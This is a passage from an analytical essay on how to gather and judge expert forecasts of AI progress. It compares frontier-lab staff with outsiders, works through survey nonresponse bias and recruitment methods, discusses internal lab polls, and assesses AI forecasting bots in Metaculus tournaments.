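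The leaders look much worse by another count. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five of its 11 forecasts by early September and marked four of those wrong. Three of the four came from company leaders: Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, and Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Prominent predictions are probably more extreme than average, and five settled forecasts are too few to calculate a useful success rate.

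The tally and Todd's ranking are compatible. If a leader predicts that something will happen within six months and it takes 12, a yes-or-no count marks the prediction as a failure. Someone who said it would take ten years made a much larger error, but may not have set a deadline that the count could mark as missed. The six-month forecast could still have been more useful to an organisation preparing for powerful AI.

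Inside access wasn't necessary for a good forecast either. In 2025, a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its writers, found that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI but left in 2024, so he no longer had access to its unreleased models.

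Todd, who has never worked at a frontier lab, thinks some of his own errors came from how he read ordinary charts. When a test is very hard, an increase from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a later increase from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the score to keep rising by 2 points would predict 12% after 10%. Epoch AI found a similar problem with Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, where the median forecast for 2025 was 20 points too low. Some respondents had assumed that the test would stay hard instead of extending the existing trend. A better method would have helped these forecasters more than secret information.

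### The trouble with a single period of fast progress

Most of these comparisons cover a few years in which AI improved unusually quickly. In such a period, a group can get excellent scores by being optimistic about everything. Suppose ten questions all depend on whether progress is fast. Optimists give the faster outcome a 70% chance on each question and cautious forecasters give it 30%, but neither group has any information about how fast progress will be.

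| | Optimists' Brier score | Cautious forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Progress is slow | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average of the two | 0.29 | 0.29 |

After a period of fast AI progress, the optimists would look like far better forecasters, although they knew no more than anyone else. Asking 100 questions instead of ten would not help, because all the answers depend on the pace of progress. To compare the two groups fairly, an organiser needs either questions whose answers depend on different things or results from periods when progress was slower than expected.

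In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) says that people with good records on AI often earned them by taking steady trends in computing and test scores seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo argues that politics, economics and culture will increasingly shape what happens with AI, and that these forecasters have a weaker record on those subjects. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* were mostly right about the technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture.

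Todd's review is consistent with this concern. Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. If lab staff had been more optimistic about everything, they would have forecast AI's test scores more accurately and its economic effects less accurately.

Intelligence analysts, like engineers at AI companies, have information that outsiders lack. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner relay a report that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than analysts who could read classified material. But the analysts chose which questions to answer on an internal prediction market, and some may have treated it as a game or picked subjects outside their specialties. The result therefore doesn't establish how well a motivated analyst with the relevant secret would have done, or how well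 an engineer at an AI company would forecast AI progress.

### How to tell knowledge from optimism

The most informative questions would be about unreleased models that turned out worse than outsiders expected. Staff who had seen such a model would predict its low score, while people who were just optimistic would predict a high one. The next table shows, for each explanation, how lab staff should compare with other experts if it alone were true.

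| Questions | If lab staff have inside knowledge | If lab staff are only more optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Their company's next model, which beats expectations | More accurate | More accurate |
| Their company's next model, which disappoints | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Models that everyone can already use | Little difference | Depends on the pace of progress |
| Technologies outside AI that advance slowly | Little difference | Less accurate |

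Most of the existing evidence belongs in the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. An organiser could make that row more useful by comparing lab staff with outsiders who are equally optimistic about AI. If the staff were still more accurate, but only about their own company's models, inside knowledge would be the likely reason. If they did equally well on other companies' models, a general understanding of the field would be more likely.

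This comparison would need more lab staff than LEAP has. Suppose inside knowledge improves a person's average Brier score by 0.05, and people's average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 20 lab employees and 20 similar outsiders, the standard error of the difference would be 0.10 × √(2/20), or about 0.03, so an advantage of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. With 60 people in each group, the standard error would be about 0.018 and the advantage would be fairly clear, provided there were enough questions with unrelated outcomes.

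A larger sample would still miss the most valuable forecasts if employees skipped questions about their own companies. Their other answers could show whether they understand the field better than other experts do, but not how much their confidential information would improve forecasts.

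## How can organisers reach the experts who decline?

Organisers could reach many more lab staff by collecting forecasts inside the companies, as Anthropic did in August 2026. They could also find out how much refusals distort a forecast by paying a random sample of refusers far more than usual to take part. Shorter questionnaires and invitations from colleagues cost less and probably help too. Organisers can use interviews and AI forecasters for some of the work that busy experts turn down, but neither supplies what only lab staff know.

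### Invitations from colleagues

Researchers who delete email from strangers may still open a message from someone they know. The first LEAP paper has ten academic co-authors from outside the Forecasting Research Institute, at universities including Stanford, Princeton and ETH Zürich. Their names may have reassured some computer scientists, though it is hard to separate this effect from that of the rest of the invitation.

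The evidence for nominations is better, because nominees seem to have joined LEAP at several times the rate of people on the institute's lists. Part of that difference probably arose because people nominate colleagues they think will say yes.

Murphy and colleagues accepted nominees who fitted one of their other recruitment categories or had more than 1,000 citations (300 for students and postgraduate researchers). These rules excluded only seven of the nominees who enrolled. The rest averaged 11.6 years of experience, slightly less than the 14 years of the people the institute had originally planned to invite. Nominations therefore brought in qualified people, but not more senior ones. The institute also received only 172 names. If each of the panel's 339 experts had named four new people, it would have received 1,356.

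People may nominate their friends, who tend to agree with them. Asking each panelist for two people likely to agree with them and two likely to disagree is meant to prevent this, but if everyone follows the instructions, the nominees will split evenly whatever the panel's own split is, even if nine-tenths of the field expects fast AI progress. For example, if 80 panelists expect fast progress and 20 expect slow progress, the 80 would name 160 people on each side and the 20 would name 40 on each side, making 200 and 200.

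People may be more willing to accept an invitation if the person who nominated them shares their views. If 40% of the nominees who agree with their nominator join, but only 20% of those who disagree, the panel gains 72 people who expect fast progress and 48 who expect slow progress. That is more balanced than the original panel, but it is still weak evidence of opinion in the field. An organiser who uses nominations should keep the newcomers' forecasts separate at first, to see whether they differ from those of people recruited in other ways.

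### Fewer questions for each person

Shorter tasks help people who are willing to forecast but can't spare 44 minutes a month. LEAP's experts take about eight minutes per question, so answering two questions instead of five or six would take about as long as ESPAI's 16-minute survey.

Organisers can ask each expert fewer questions without dropping any from the survey, as ESPAI did. According to AI Impacts, most ESPAI questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Because each group is chosen at random, it is still a fair sample of everyone who took part. With 2,778 respondents, a question that goes to 5% of them gets about 139 answers, which gives a percentage a margin of error of about 8 points. If the question goes to half of them, the margin is under 3 points.

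Splitting a questionnaire works much less well for the small groups that organisers most want to hear from. If LEAP gave each question to half of its 20 panelists from five leading AI companies, the margin of error would be about 31 points. Splitting also makes it harder to identify good forecasters, because someone who answers two questions a month needs three times as long to build a record as someone who answers six.

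Organisers can also save experts time by asking them only about their own specialism. Much of the effort in the XPT went into reading about unfamiliar fields, which a machine-learning researcher could skip if she were not asked about pandemics. LEAP's prize rules already allow something like this, because answering a question never reduces a panelist's chance of winning.

However, specialists may be too optimistic about their own technology, as the XPT's experts on green energy seem to have been. Suppose 40 robotics researchers give household robots a 60% chance of success by some date, while 60 other AI researchers give them 20%. The average is 36% if everyone answers and 60% if only the specialists do. The specialists may know more or just be enthusiastic, and an organiser who asked only them can't investigate which. It would be safer to give each question to all the specialists and a random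 sample of the others.

Letting people choose their questions is riskier than assigning them, because lab staff could skip exactly those on which they have inside information.

### Surveys inside the labs

Confidentiality is harder for outside organisers to deal with, because an employee can't be sure what her company allows. If the company runs the survey itself, she has permission to answer, and the company can check the results before releasing them.

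*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest exercise of this kind, in which Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to American adults. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), 1,334 employees from every department answered an internal poll from 9 to 12 August 2026, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults later that month.

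| Belief | Anthropic staff | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% of adults |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 59% | 26% of adults who use AI at work |

The poll reached about 67 times as many frontier-lab employees as LEAP has from five companies. This suggests many lab staff will give their views on the future of AI when their employer asks. Anthropic had also surveyed its engineers and researchers in August 2025, though its main findings concern how they were using Claude, not what they expected.

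But the 2026 poll was an opinion survey, so it does not show how accurate the staff are. Comparing them with the public does not show this either, because almost any group of AI specialists would probably be more confident than the public about a Nobel-level discovery. The 52-point gap could come from inside knowledge, general expertise or optimism. Staff in every department took part, including many who may know little about unreleased models. To find out what insiders know, an organiser would have to ask them LEAP's questions, record their probabilities and score the answers.

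Heavy use of AI may also make people overrate it. In a METR (2026) survey, respondents estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026 and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group examined, which METR suspects is because they had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. An early look at respondents' public work suggested that some of the highest estimates were too high.

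Companies already rely on staff judgments for important decisions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument that its Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research. The model had reached the top of most relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The survey was small, and the respondents' employer had an interest in the answer. METR's review is a partial remedy, because outsiders could examine how Anthropic had used the survey.

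A company that runs its own survey chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the results. Anthropic released its 2026 results in October, a month before it listed its shares. Nothing suggests that it held back less flattering results, but readers can't rule this out for any company that surveys its own staff. Staff may also hesitate to tell their employer that its next model will disappoint. An outside evaluator or a government institute could reduce both problems by writing the questions, holding the individual answers itself and committing in advance to publish the aggregate results.

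An aggregate forecast can still reveal a company's secret. If 20 employees of one company forecast whether its next model will pass a test, and their average is 95% when outsiders expect 30%, people will guess that the model has already passed. Combining forecasts from four companies hides this better. If 20 people at each company answer, and only one company's staff know the result while the other 60 people forecast 30%, the average is (20 × 95% + 60 × 30%) ÷ 80, or about 46%. The median is 30%, which hides the secret completely but also loses the inside information that made the exercise worthwhile.

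Organisers could avoid some of this conflict by asking lab staff about the field as a whole, or by sealing their forecasts until the model is public. Sealed forecasts would be revealed too late to warn anyone, but organisers could use them to check whether lab staff are more accurate than other forecasters and decide how much weight to give the staff's broader forecasts.

Insiders could also help judge whether forecasts came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers how people would check a prediction that AI will soon be able to automate AI research. Employees of AI companies should be able to tell fairly easily, but public evidence could lag if the companies don't quickly release their most powerful systems. A panel that relies on public evidence might therefore mark a correct forecast as wrong.

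### Paying a random sample of refusers

None of these methods shows what the experts who still decline think. To find out, an organiser can choose some of them at random and try much harder to recruit them. AI Impacts' idea of paying some people far more than $50 and measuring the effect could be one way to do this.

For example, an organiser might invite 1,000 researchers to estimate the chance of some event. Of these, 150 answer, and their average estimate is 30%. The organiser then picks 85 of the 850 others at random and offers each $1,000 for a short call. Fifty-one accept, and their average estimate is 20%.

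If those 51 are typical of all 850, the average for the whole group is 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 20%, or 21.5%, so the original forecast was 8.5 points too high. This estimate is rough because the follow-up includes so few people. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the original forecast could plausibly be about 2 to 15 points too high. The follow-up costs $51,000 in payments, while the same offer to all 850 would have cost about $510,000.

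That leaves 34 people who turned down $1,000, and they represent 340 of the original 1,000 people. The next table shows how much their views could matter.

| Average forecast among people who still refuse | Estimated average for all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 21.5% |
| 30% | 25% |

The follow-up reduced the share of the group whose answers are unknown from 85% to 34%. In this example, the original figure of 30% would be right only if the people who still refused averaged 45%, well above both groups that answered. Organisers would have learned almost nothing from a smaller payment that persuaded only five of the 85.

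The method depends on choosing the refusers at random. If the organiser pursued only those who seemed friendly, their answers might resemble those of the first 150 and wrongly suggest that there was no bias. The call should also be short, with one or two of the most important questions, so that people don't refuse because of the time it takes.

When few people at some policy organisations responded, LEAP's organisers invited up to 20 more people from each organisation with a response rate of 10% or less, and ten more from each with a rate between 10% and 20%. This produced more forecasts from those organisations, but only from people who were willing to forecast, so it revealed little about the colleagues who had declined.

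An easier test is to compare people who answered at once with people who answered only after several reminders. If the late answers are much lower, refusers might have given lower ones still. But someone who answers the fifth email may just be slow with email, and could have little in common with people who never answer.

High payments to refusers also create a problem for repeated panels. Once researchers hear that people who declined received $1,000, some who would have accepted $50 will decline and wait. The method is therefore better suited to an occasional check than to every round of LEAP. An offer of $1,000 may not persuade many people at frontier labs, but even if it failed, organisers would learn more about how much money matters to those people.

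### Questions from experts, probabilities from forecasters

An expert who won't forecast every month might still agree to one conversation. Organisers could ask her which events would change her mind about AI, then pay skilled forecasters to estimate how likely those events are.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance and would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, supplied the probabilities.

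The forecasters also said how much each event would change their view of extinction risk, and McCaslin and colleagues used these answers to measure how informative the questions were. A good question must concern an event that could realistically happen and would change people's minds. The table compares two events for a forecaster who puts the extinction risk at 2%. It uses a simplified measure, the average change in her estimate, in percentage points, once she learned whether the event happened.

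| Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1% | 1.6 points |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 0.1 points |

The second event would be far more alarming, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is less useful.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two popular platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average. The interview questions also covered different subjects, with harms from AI making up 20% of their topics but only 7% of those on the platforms.

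These results come from eight people, and questions about extinction in 2100 are very hard to answer. Still, the forecasters were relatively sceptical about AI risk, while the specialists put it at 17% on average. The specialists therefore came up with questions that mattered to people who disagreed with them.

In a post about what to do after the XPT, Avital Morris and the Forecasting Research Institute write that experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about existential risk but agreed on many of the tournament's short-term questions, so the answers to those questions would not show which group was right about existential risk. The institute planned a long-running panel of forecasters and question-writers, who would often, but not always, be the same people.

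LEAP uses experts' ideas in a similar way. In the first wave, panelists described the main cognitive limitations of AI in their own words. Murphy and colleagues turned the answers into a list of limitations, including false information, shallow reasoning and a lack of long-term memory. In the second wave, panelists forecast how many of their colleagues would still consider each limitation serious at the end of 2030.

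Interviews spare experts the monthly work and the public test of their accuracy, but they take a lot of staff time. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each, perhaps with help from language models. The organiser's choice of experts also determines which subjects come up in interviews. All the experts in this study were highly concerned about AI risk, and a different group might have proposed different events.

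The larger problem is that experts who only write questions don't tell organisers what they expect to happen. If only superforecasters answer those questions, the published probabilities may still be too low, as the superforecasters' were for AI tests in the XPT. Interviews don't get around confidentiality either, because engineers can't reveal confidential test results in conversation any more than in a forecast.

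### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer hundreds of questions without getting bored or needing a $2,000 payment, and on some questions they now forecast nearly as well as professionals. From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament with 173 bots, programs that use language models to search for information and make forecasts. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Typical questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March.

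Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of the ten best bots with those of the professionals. On its scale, zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals' lead in 2026 was small enough that it could have been due to chance. They did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The best of Metaculus's own bots used GPT-5.1, and newer models have since appeared, so today's bots may well be better than those tested.

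Bots are a reasonable substitute for experts who decline when public information can answer the question, but they can't replace someone who has seen an unreleased model. The bots in the tournament relied on news services and web searches, which don't include secret test results. For example, a bot answering LEAP's question about software tasks in April 2026 could not have looked up the Mythos result that METR published in May.

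Adding more bots doesn't solve this, because they use much of the same news and often the same models. In the spring tournament, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but accuracy fell as Metaculus added weaker bots.

Bots can also pick up their designers' assumptions. Metaculus told its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is sensible advice for most questions about elections or car sales, but the same habit may be one reason superforecasters' estimates of AI progress were too low. The tournament's questions also all resolved within months, so it provides little evidence about how well bots forecast 2030.

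Bots could still make it easier to recruit lab staff. An organiser could have bots answer every question in a survey and ask staff only the one or two that depend on what is happening inside their companies. At eight minutes a question, an engineer would spend less than 20 minutes a month.
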